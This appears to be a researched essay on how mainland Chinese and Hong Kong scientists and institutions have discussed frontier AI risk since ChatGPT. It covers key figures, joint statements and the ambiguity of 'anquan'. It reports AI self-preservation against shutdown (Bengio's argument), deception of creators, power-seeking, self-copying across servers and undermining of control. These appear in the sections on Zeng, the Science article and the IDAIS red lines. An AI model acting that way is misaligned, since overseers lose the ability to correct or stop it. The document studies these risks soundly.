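# How Researchers in Mainland China and Hong Kong Have Discussed Frontier AI Risk Since ChatGPT

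## Who takes part in the debate, and how far public statements can be trusted

Researchers, company leaders and officials in mainland China and Hong Kong have debated the dangers of frontier AI with growing intensity since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They disagree about whether people could lose control of such systems, how soon that might happen, and whether it deserves more attention than fraud, cyberattacks or social disorder.

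Chinese scientists do discuss the risks of AI publicly, though some foreigners have doubted it. The American defence analyst Thomas Mahnken told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China about the risks. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay based mostly on Chinese-language speeches and articles, calls that assumption silly and cites enough speeches to support the point. It is much harder to tell from the speeches what the speakers believe, because they all live under a party-state that polices public speech.

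### The institutions

Many of the best-known scientific voices come from state-backed laboratories and a few universities. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit founded in 2018, was among the first Chinese organisations to build large language models. Its chairman, Huang Tiejun, is also a professor at Peking University. Shanghai AI Laboratory, led by Zhou Bowen, does some of the country's most substantial work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Computer scientists at Tsinghua University take part in the debate, as does the university's policy institute, the Institute for AI International Governance. Zeng Yi is the most visible figure at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and also runs a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance.

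China has no single body like the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up to test models. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* matched parts of their job to several Chinese organisations. It listed Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research, evaluations and international cooperation, BAAI and the Tsinghua institute for international cooperation, and the committee TC260 for standards. TC260 writes AI safety standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main AI regulator. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank, tests models with an industry alliance. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT anonymises most of the results it reports. In February 2025 leading institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as a counterpart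 to the foreign institutes. Its prominent figures include the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to China's cabinet, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

The companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu AI, Huawei and Moonshot AI) are better known abroad. Several release open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run. They speak as businesses with products to sell and as firms that must file a model with the CAC before legally launching it to the public.

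Experts and government overlap in this debate. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhou Bowen chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, and his deputies come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre that evaluates security technology. When Zhou calls for more attention to frontier risks, he speaks as a scientist, the head of a state-backed laboratory and someone who helps write the rules.

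Hong Kong's researchers work mainly in its universities. Ma Yi of the University of Hong Kong, for example, tries to build models whose workings people can fully explain mathematically. The city has its own legal system and more open access to foreign websites than the mainland, but Beijing's 2020 national security law limits speech there too.

### What *anquan* means

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" (preventing accidents) and "security" (preventing attacks or threats to the state). 光明网's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026) is a state-media report on a talk about how to set limits for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision. It includes the statement that, in the age of AI, "*anquan* is the precondition of development". This could mean that developers should make sure their systems behave before spreading them (safety), or that the country should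 guard against hackers, hostile powers and unrest before pursuing growth (security).

The context favours translating the word as "safety", because the speaker, Fang Binxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, had warned about agents that overstep their authority even though the technology isn't defective. But he also presented this as a problem for the cybersecurity field. A translator who saw only the sentence itself could not choose confidently.

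Official texts raise the same difficulty. In October 2023 TC260 published a draft standard for chatbots and similar services, with an English title that began "Basic security requirements". Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, instead titled it *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), reasoning that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and much less with sabotage. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which introduces the final text, describes the standard as meant to improve "safety and security".

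*Anquan* also has a political side, which foreign readers most often miss. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, examined the standards that the CAC released in March 2025. They require developers to guard against 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. One set of sample questions, co-written by a body central to drafting the standards, treats the promotion of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Good results on *anquan* tests may therefore show that a company's chatbot refuses to help terrorists, that it follows the Party line on Taiwan, or both.

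Because of this, readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the AI *anquan* commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a surprising agreement with Western developers about catastrophic risk. Colville read the commitments as a Party-led initiative that puts political security first, and pointed out that ten of the signatories had contributed to the CAC's standards. That overlap is good evidence that the companies knew the political meaning of *anquan*, but they may also have meant other things by it, since the same testing system can be used to check for both forbidden opinions and help with weapons.

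### AGI, loss of control and existential risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at most mental tasks, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. Speakers use both terms loosely. Huang, for instance, has described machines that can do anything humans can do and work orders of magnitude faster, which goes well beyond matching people. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of human power over the future.

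Loss of control, in Chinese *shikong*, is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, but Chinese speakers sometimes use the term for less drastic problems. When Tsinghua's Zhang Bo said in 2022 that "we have already lost control" of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary, he was referring to neural networks that behave unpredictably, not to a machine takeover. Fan Yaolin (范尧林, 2026), who works at a research centre of the industry ministry, uses the word for a failure of institutions in *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能*, an essay on what kind of AGI people need. Fan rejects an AGI that is general in its abilities but *shikong* in its governance, meaning that nobody can observe it, trace its actions or constrain it.

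The related word *kekong*, "controllable", is even vaguer. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Forum* that in Chinese policy it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. How often officials mention "control" is therefore weak evidence of how many of them fear rogue AI.

### The Western debate as a baseline

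People in the West disagree about AI risk. Some fear catastrophe soon. In September 2026, three researchers at the American company Anthropic warned that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade, according to a Chinese newspaper report that Cowhig (2026) translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. Others put present harms first, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and lost jobs. A third group thinks the danger is exaggerated, or worries more about delay; Mahnken's main concern was that the United States would not "go fast enough". Many people fit none of these descriptions. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, for example, rejects "cult-like deference" to all-powerful computers, but argues in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) that the United States and China should slow their race. Governments disagree too. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI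 regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the American president turned down global rules while China's leader asked for cooperation. The label "Western" is also loose. Logogram uses it for a community that centres on the United States and Britain but whose members come from everywhere and move between countries.

### Reading speech under constraint

Prominent people in China generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines, usually without being ordered to. Some also act as mouthpieces, repeating messages they may not agree with. Logogram accepts both points but argues that experts have considerable freedom to speak on questions where the leadership has not settled on a clear view, and that what they choose to say on those questions gives some indication of what they think.

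There seems to be fairly wide room to discuss advanced AI in public. In January 2026 the Party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*, printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng (彭) and Zeng (曾), 2026), a conversation between a staff commentator and Zeng Yi on why the world is paying attention to superintelligence. State media also carried the Anthropic researchers' warning. Official statements varied that autumn. In September, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) described Beijing dismissing the American alarm as "fearmongering". Two months later the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI might come to threaten human survival.

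*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) dates the *Qiushi* warning to 16 November and reports the view of Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on existential risk. The post adds that some may read the article as the journal's own opinion rather than a shift in policy, and that it does not call for slowing down. In the version on the journal's website, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), the warning follows deepfakes, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, in a passage arguing that no country can manage such risks alone. The warning therefore supports a case for international governance that China was already making. Its writers may believe it, but publishing it is not strong evidence that they do.

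It is hard to tell from wording alone whether a researcher is repeating the official line. In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke of "inherent and secondary" AI risks, using *yansheng* for "secondary". In November Fang Binxing used the same term, in the phrase *yansheng anquan*, in the title of his talk on agents. He may have been echoing Xi, or Xi's speechwriters may have taken the term from specialists like him.

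Logogram gives good reason to doubt another suspicion, that Chinese talk of AI safety is meant to make foreign rivals lower their guard. Most of the statements it collects are in Chinese and appeared on local platforms, and many come from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences that nobody promoted in English. If they were meant to deceive foreigners, their main effect would have been to worry the Chinese public. Fang's talk fits this pattern, since he gave it at the anniversary meeting of a Chinese professional society.

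The argument does not cover English-language open letters, joint statements with foreign scientists, or speeches at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, where foreigners are part of the audience. A speech that nobody staged for foreigners may still have a domestic purpose, since officials who set budgets and write rules are listening. Logogram itself suggests that some experts may comment in order to join a global class of farsighted technologists, and that this is more likely the more recent and less substantive their engagement is. Money can also be a motive. Zhang Bo, for example, is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems. Western experts have such motives too, so readers have reason to consider what any speaker stands to gain, but no special reason to distrust Chinese speakers.

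A researcher's track record helps more than their tone in judging whether to trust their public statements. Huang wrote about machines surpassing the human brain in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, so fashion does not explain his interest. Zhou began discussing the subject publicly much later, but his laboratory devotes money and staff to it. Outsiders can infer almost nothing from silence. A scientist who thought China's own AI drive was reckless would have strong reasons not to say so, so the public record probably understates how common that opinion is. It is much less clear whether the record also understates fear of AI in general.

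### Concordia AI's double role

Much of what English-speaking readers know about this debate comes through Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation independent of the government. It publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China* and a recurring survey of the field, including *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Concordia AI also takes part in the debate it reports on. It tests models on its own risk-monitoring platform and hosts a safety forum at WAIC. Its founder, Brian Tse, handed out the first edition of the survey at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Kwan Yee Ng, another leader, belongs to the writing group of the International AI Safety Report (Rismani, McGlynn and colleagues, 2026).

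Concordia AI also has a position to promote. In a podcast, Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Ng presented its work as a counter to influential voices who claim that China does not care about AI risk. An organisation with that aim is likely to look for scientists who worry about frontier AI, so its newsletter may quote them more often than scientists who dismiss the subject. Its reporting can still be accurate, and some of it does not help its case. The 2024 survey reported that industry associations cared mainly about content and data security, and in May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safety against loss of control was stagnating in the models it tested. Its quotations and dates are valuable, but its impression of how common a view is needs a check against sources with other leanings, such as the China Media Project.

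### Turning points, November 2022 to December 2026

Many of these dates come from Concordia AI's reports, notably *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) for early 2025, the *Special Edition* for July 2025, and *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* and *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* for the first half of 2026.

- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** An American open letter asks for a six-month pause in training the largest models; Huang Tiejun signs it.
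- **October 2023:** TC260 publishes its draft standard for generative AI services.
- **November 2023:** China signs the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit.
- **May 2024:** Chinese and American officials hold talks on AI, and a two-year freeze follows.
- **December 2024:** Seventeen Chinese companies sign AI safety commitments.
- **February 2025:** Chinese institutions launch CnAISDA at the Paris AI summit.
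- **July 2025:** WAIC releases a Global AI Governance Action Plan.
- **March 2026:** AI safety enters a Chinese Five-Year Plan for the first time.
- **May 2026:** Presidents Trump and Xi agree to set up a government dialogue on AI.
- **July 2026:** Xi speaks at WAIC and, by DigiChina's account, mentions loss of control of AI for the first known time.
- **September 2026:** TC260 issues version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, and the new dialogue holds its first session, as Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported.
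- **November 2026:** *Qiushi* prints its warning about human survival; days later Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, and Trump announces agreement on "joint guardrails".

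## What leading mainland scientists have said and signed

Seven people appear repeatedly in the public record of mainland scientists' views on extreme AI risk. Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen, Zhang Bo, Zeng Yi, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin work on AI, while Xue Lan studies how governments handle new technology. All seven have warned about advanced AI, but they disagree about where the danger comes from, and some of their arguments are much better than others.

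### Huang Tiejun

Huang was optimistic in his 2015 article. He hoped that a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people and would let humanity outgrow its physical limits, though he acknowledged that it might bring devils instead of angels. By 2021 he had turned to the dangers, publishing a paper with six co-authors on technical countermeasures to the security risks of AGI. Logogram counts the paper among the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of the subject.

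Huang and his co-authors traced the risk to three sources: people cannot interpret what happens inside a model, algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and a system may develop a "consciousness" that nobody can control. They proposed understanding AI systems better, aligning and controlling them, and standardising their architecture, training, data and security. Western safety researchers would recognise most of this. The three sources roughly match an older Western division of AI safety into assurance (whether people can check what the system is doing), robustness (whether it keeps working when conditions change) and specification (whether its goals are the ones people meant).

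The paper is much weaker on how to do this. Its authors wanted to base AGI on meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, partly because they thought this would make it easier to interpret. Logogram objects that one general learning mechanism might be more abstract than a collection of specialised ones, and so harder to interpret. The paper also calls evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate rules and keep the best, a feasible way to give AGI human values, but its next paragraph says that this would be extremely difficult and that only emulating a whole human brain would work.

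Huang has never withdrawn his support for the March 2023 pause letter, which applied to models larger than OpenAI's GPT-4, but by mid-2025 he was advising stronger safety measures instead of limits on capability. When an interviewer asked whether it was contradictory to push both capability and safety, he played on the Chinese word for "contradiction", literally "spear-shield", and answered that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear of its sharpness. In the same interview he credited the pause letter with holding back GPT-5, which is implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime.

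The shield image suits some dangers. Banks can defend themselves against AI-assisted fraud, and power companies against AI-assisted hacking, because someone else is using the AI against them. The image fits badly with the third danger in Huang's own paper, a system that its makers cannot control. Better containment and monitoring might count as a shield there too, but they would have to be ready before the spear was finished, and advice to keep sharpening it does not ensure that.

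Huang has also called for spending as much on responding to risk as on development, but he doubts this will happen. It has not happened at his own institution, BAAI, which Logogram says has not been a major producer of safety research. He still expects AGI to do a great deal of good and thinks it will arrive around 2045. He describes its core mission as guarding and expanding human civilisation.

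Huang distinguishes between technologies that frighten people all at once, as the atomic bomb did, and so provoke a response, and technologies that do slow damage that is hard to measure, as chemical fertilisers do through pollution. He puts the spread of low-quality AI text in the second group.

### Zhou Bowen

Zhou spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States and later ran AI at JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer, before taking over Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to Concordia AI, he stressed at a 2023 forum how hard it is to align AI with human values and predicted that aligning a model would eventually need more computing power than training it.

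Zhou presented his best-known idea, the "AI-45° Law", at WAIC in July 2024. On a graph with capability along the bottom and safety up the side, the line climbs at 45 degrees if the two improve at equal rates, and flattens if capability improves faster. Zhou has often complained that work on safety lags behind. He also suggested yellow lines, which would serve as warnings, and red lines. The American evaluation group METR had published a similar graph shortly before, with dangerous capabilities on one axis and protective measures on the other, and Logogram suspects that it influenced him.

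The law works well as a slogan for balance, but it has two problems as a rule for making decisions. First, the angle of a line depends on the units on the axes, and there is no agreed unit of safety, so a developer could get 45 degrees by changing the scale of an axis. Second, equal rates preserve any initial gap. If safety is already behind, as Zhou believes, the line has to be steeper than 45 degrees until safety catches up with capability.

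The paper that describes the law also contains the "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI", which ranks safety techniques in three layers. Zhou and his co-authors borrowed the idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who ranked three kinds of causal reasoning, from lowest to highest: noticing that things go together, working out what happens if one changes something, and imagining what would have happened if something had been different.

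- **Approximate alignment:** developers train a model on examples of acceptable behaviour, or make it unlearn dangerous material.
- **Intervenable:** people can reach into the system and correct it more precisely, for instance by training it on feedback from humans or other AI models.
- **Reflectable:** the system examines its own actions, revises its understanding of human values and uses a model of the world to foresee the consequences of what it does.

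The paper described o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as already extending partly into the top layer. It predicted that safety would depend more on the upper two layers as systems progressed from perception and reasoning to making decisions, acting autonomously and collaborating. Western researchers have proposed ideas similar to the top layer. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model consults a written list of values when it makes ethical decisions, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, has long argued that machines should stay uncertain about what people want.

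Logogram finds some of the sorting odd. Unlearning is in the bottom layer and training on feedback is in the middle one, although both often adjust a model in much the same way. Some entries, such as "scalable oversight" (supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors), are research goals rather than methods that anyone can apply. The order is a deeper problem. The top layer, which the ladder ranks as the most advanced form of safety, most needs outside checking because it relies on the system's own reflection, and a deceptive system could produce excellent reflections.

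Zhou extended the scheme at WAIC in July 2025, when he proposed a five-level scale for AGI with safety standards for each level. A system at the fourth level, the "Architect", would surpass 99% of human experts in many fields. It should also, according to Concordia AI's summary of the speech, have "evolutionary reflective capabilities", a phrase that is hard to turn into a test.

He also wants developers to move from "make AI safe" to "make safe AI", by building safety in from the start instead of adding it to a finished model. His main example is the laboratory's SafeWork project. The reasoning model SafeWork-R1 learned first from worked examples of reasoning and then through reinforcement learning, in which a program checked its answers and rewarded the correct ones. Its developers say this gave the model an intrinsic ability to reason about safety. Logogram sees little difference between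 this and how other companies train their models, and points out that researchers who speak of safety by design usually mean new architectures or mathematical guarantees. Still, the tests his laboratory runs on models are better evidence than his slogans that he takes safety seriously.

### Zhang Bo

Zhang Bo, who helped found Tsinghua's AI research group in 1978, worries mainly about the defects of today's technology. He divides the history of AI into three generations. First-generation programs followed rules written by experts and were rigid. Second-generation programs learn from data and are far more capable, but they break easily, and people cannot fully control or explain them. Zhang thinks a third generation must fix these faults by combining knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power.

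But Zhang has also argued that if machines are to become intelligent, "we cannot make them completely obey human 'control'", because they need some freedom and initiative. On that view, a third generation of AI might be sturdier and easier to explain than deep learning, but a highly intelligent machine would remain partly beyond control whatever its design. Zhang has not reconciled the two positions. He can defend both if "controllable" means only that people can limit a system's freedom. He may mean this, since he also wants people to restrict and regulate any machine whose intelligence surpasses theirs.

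In a speech at Wuzhen in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Zhang distinguished misuse (*lanyong*) from accident (*wuyong*). He wanted the law and public opinion to restrain people who deliberately misuse AI. For accidents, he recommended rigorous evaluation, supervision of the whole process from research to use, and remedies prepared in advance. The distinction is useful because a fraudster can misuse even a model that works perfectly, and one that malfunctions can harm honest users. It is less useful for a system that works against its users to reach some goal of its own, since nobody has misused the system and "accident" understates what it does.

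In 2022, Zhang dismissed the risk of people misusing AI to create weapons and ranked deepfake fraud above it. That ranking looks worse now. By April 2026, his Tsinghua colleagues Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had signed a warning that AI might soon help people design dangerous pathogens.

### Zeng Yi

Zeng gave the fullest recent statement of his views at a panel on Capitol Hill. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) dates the panel to the evening of 29 April 2026, the morning of 30 April in Beijing. Senator Bernie Sanders had ignored the US Treasury Secretary's criticism of him for inviting Chinese scientists. He questioned Zeng and Xue alongside Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a full transcript.

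Zeng told Sanders that nobody has scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe enough to rule out catastrophe, or a practical method for doing so. He said AI could escape control if people hand decisions over to it, or if they fail to notice whether, when and how they should step in. Failing to notice becomes more likely as systems work faster than people can follow. This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on a machine having bad intentions. Zeng added that catastrophe doesn't require superintelligence, since people already misunderstand the systems they use. He accused companies of encouraging the public to see understanding and even feeling in systems that only process information.

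Zeng's appeal to mathematics is weaker. Early in the twentieth century, David Hilbert hoped to show that mathematics was complete, consistent and decidable, but Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing later proved that this was impossible. Zeng concluded that provably 100% safe AI may be impossible too. But Turing's result rules out a single procedure that settles certain questions about every possible program. It does not stop engineers from proving particular things about a particular program, especially one designed with the proof in mind. The real obstacles are that nobody can define "safe" precisely enough to prove it, or trace how a large model's billions of parameters produce its behaviour. Zeng's practical advice, to maximise safety and not count on perfection, still holds.

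Zeng's most original claim, and the one most open to challenge, is that AI is a mirror of human society. His Beijing institute built ForesightSafety Bench, a set of safety tests covering 94 classes of threat. He says every class has a counterpart in human society, because the models learned their bad behaviour from records of what people do. He therefore thinks much of the remedy is for people to change. In 2023 he wrote that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants, and asked why it should be kind to us if we are not kind to other species. When Sanders read this back to him, Zeng disagreed with Krueger's darker reading of the comparison. He thinks people could become more humane and teach AI to be "super altruistic", so that humans, machines and animals live together in what he calls a symbiotic society.

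The mirror explains a good deal about manipulation and lying, which models can pick up from text, but it does not explain loss of control, the danger that many Western researchers fear most. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian Turing Award winner, told the US Senate in 2023 that loss of control could follow when an AI has a goal that implies preserving itself. Almost any goal does, since a system cannot finish its task if it is switched off. Training data free of human cruelty would not remove that reason to resist being switched off. It is also unsurprising that all 94 classes have human counterparts, because the researchers had only human words, such as "deception", to describe them.

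Zeng has continued to work on the subject through official channels. In March 2026, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), he led more than 50 experts in planning a report on how to understand and govern frontier AI risk, with Xue among the advisers.

### Xue Lan

Xue treats the same dangers as a problem of government. He told Sanders that the international response had been "fragmented" because nobody can foresee all the risks, technology changes faster than rules do, and geopolitical rivalry divides the major AI countries. He rejects the idea of an AI race between the United States and China. He argued that disruptive inventions have displaced the leaders in other industries, so today's leading AI companies may not stay ahead, and that the real contest is a global one to build useful and safe models.

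He described China's approach as "agile", meaning that the state acts quickly, accepts that its first rules will have gaps and fixes them later. It also works with companies rather than trying to catch them out, and avoids heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public. This approach makes sense for harms that a country can survive and learn from, but is poorly suited to an irreversible failure, because fixing the rules afterwards would be too late. The Chinese measures he listed included laws on personal information, data and cybersecurity, rules for generative AI and voluntary company commitments. He named no rule specifically on loss of control, and he conceded that the system had weaknesses.

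Xue's request to the two governments is modest. He wants them to work on safety standards, technology and protocols, where he said both sides would gain because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". The edited answers that his institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG, published two weeks later in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) specify protocols "for emergencies". He also asked both countries to help poorer ones get access to AI.

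Xue and Zhou both spoke at the safety forum that Concordia AI hosted at WAIC in July 2026, alongside Bengio and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy on technology. Topics included open-weight models, global governance and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next ones more capable. Xue's institute held a larger forum on 18 July, with more than 300 participants, on how to turn agreement about global AI governance into action, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). That evening CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, discussed frontier safety and critical infrastructure in a closed meeting, so some of the most specific discussion of these risks may never become public.

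### Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have mattered more as conveners and co-signers than as theorists. Zhang, a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, said in 2023 that every technology is like nuclear technology, and that if humankind had a choice it might have been best never to discover uranium and radium. Wasil and Durgin (2024) include his remark among the dozens by Chinese and American experts that they translated or collected in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*.

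The comparison expresses regret about a discovery that nobody can take back, which is striking from someone who has spent a career building the technology. It is less useful as a guide to policy. Governments can restrict nuclear weapons partly because the materials are rare and hard to process, whereas anyone can copy the files of an open-weight model. Uranium also has no goals, so the comparison fits what people might do with AI better than what AI might do on its own.

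The clearest argument under both men's names is "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which the journal *Science* published in May 2024. Its 25 authors, listed in SciTechDaily's *Leading AI Scientists Warn of Unleashing Risks Beyond Human Control*, include Yao, Zhang, Xue and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. As summarised in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, the article argues that AI is improving quickly at hacking, social manipulation and planning. A system with undesirable goals could use these skills to win people's trust, acquire resources and influence decision-makers, and it could copy itself across servers around the world before anyone stopped it. The article therefore calls on governments to be ready to license the development of such systems, limit their autonomy in important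 social roles, and halt development when worrying abilities appear.

A sceptic would object that the middle of this argument shows what a system with bad goals could do, but much less about how likely such a system is. The proposed remedy also depends on regulators recognising a worrying ability in time, which Zeng doubts. And because the article has 25 authors, readers cannot tell from it which parts Yao or Zhang would defend individually.

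### The joint statements

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, is a single sentence that treats the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang Ya-Qin is ninth on the list of signatories and Zeng is fifteenth. Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua, Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, Hongwei Qin of the AI company SenseTime and Brian Tse of Concordia AI also signed. The other five scientists, including Huang, who had backed the pause two months earlier, are not among the first two hundred names.

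Taking part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) required more, because participants met in person and argued over a text. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Bengio and Russell started the series at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023. The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* show which of the seven signed at each of the first four meetings.

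| | Ditchley, October 2023 | Beijing, March 2024 | Venice, September 2024 | Shanghai, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang Tiejun | not listed | signed | not listed | not listed |
| Zhou Bowen | not listed | not listed | not listed | attended, not listed |
| Zhang Bo | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| Zeng Yi | signed | signed | signed | not listed |
| Andrew Yao | signed | signed | signed | signed |
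| Zhang Ya-Qin | signed | signed | records differ | signed |
| Xue Lan | not listed | signed | signed | signed |

Zhang Ya-Qin helped convene the Venice meeting. He is missing from that list of signatories, but *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, lists him as a signatory.

At Ditchley the signatories asked governments to define red lines and to keep the ability to shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. Developers would have to convince regulators in advance that their most advanced models would not cross the lines, and would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The four mainland scientists who signed were Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and HongJiang Zhang, the founding chairman of BAAI.

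The signatories at the Beijing meeting specified the red lines. Nobody should develop AI that can, on its own, copy or improve itself, seek power, deceive its creators, help to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. They warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", Silicon UK reported. This statement drew the widest support from mainland industry. Its signatories included Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI; Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research; and Tian Tian, the chief executive of RealAI, though RealAI's chief scientist, Zhang Bo, did not sign.

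Some of these lines would be easier to enforce than others. An evaluator can test whether a model copies itself to another computer. "Seeking power" is much harder to define, and a ban on self-improvement becomes hard to apply once developers use AI in much of their own research.

In Venice, the group turned to enforcement. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reports three proposals: agreements among national safety authorities for emergencies, a framework under which developers show those authorities that they are not crossing red lines, and funds for independent research on safety and ways to verify developers' claims. The signatories also suggested that countries could make access to their markets depend on meeting global standards, according to a passage reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. New mainland signatories included Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's chief scientist,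 and two researchers from Zhou's laboratory.

The Shanghai text of July 2025 contained the strongest warning about loss of control. Earlier statements had described the danger as largely in the future, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' efforts at control. They called for evaluations before and after release, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems that are safe by design. Two employees of the state-affiliated think tank CAICT signed, as did Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the AI company StepFun.

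Zhou's absence from that list is surprising, because he attended the meeting, his laboratory helped host it, two of his researchers signed, and he himself advocates safety by design. As the head of a state-backed laboratory, he may have less freedom to sign than a professor does, or he may have objected to some of the wording. The public record doesn't show why he didn't sign, and it would be a mistake to assume he disagreed. He later joined Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), where all four served in their individual capacities.

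By the fifth dialogue, held in London on 17–19 April 2026, attention had shifted from what AI might do on its own to how people might misuse it. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the resulting statement. The signatories warned that within a year people with minimal resources would have some of the hacking abilities that only states used to have, and that biological misuse would soon follow. They wanted a legal compact, and not just voluntary promises, to require tests before release and to delay dangerous models. They singled out open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall one after releasing it, and suggested removing the most hazardous biological knowledge from training data. Chinese companies release many open-weight models, so this was more awkward for Chinese scientists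 to sign than a general warning about extinction. The declaration mentioned loss of control only as one of the later dangers for which the world should prepare.

A signature on the London declaration is also weak evidence that someone agrees with every detail, because its Chinese and English texts differ. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the official Chinese translation above the English original. The English text puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Some damage from cyberattacks is "likely" in the English but hard to avoid in the Chinese. These are probably translation errors, but few signatories can have checked every figure before signing.

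On 22 October 2025, between the Shanghai and London meetings, the Future of Life Institute, the American group behind the 2023 pause letter, released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that the ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The institute also listed an AI executive called Peng Zhang as a signatory, probably the Zhipu AI chief who had signed the Beijing red lines. Zeng told Sanders's panel that he and Xue had backed the statement too.

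None of these accounts mentions Huang, Zhou or Zhang Bo, but there are almost 65,000 signatures, so they may still have signed. The ban would be hard to reconcile with Huang's later advice about the spear. It is more consistent with Zeng's position than it may seem, because he told the panel that he opposed only the present design of powerful AI, not powerful AI itself.

A signature is good evidence that someone was willing to let colleagues, officials and the public connect them with a warning. In China, signing may carry some risk, or bring rewards such as invitations and standing abroad. Signatures are poor evidence of how likely the signers think a catastrophe is, because no one had to give a probability to sign any of these texts. Sustained involvement is stronger evidence of concern. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have spent two and a half years organising the dialogues, which is hard to explain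 as politeness. But the same few people account for a large share of the mainland names, so the five statements are not five independent samples of Chinese scientific opinion.

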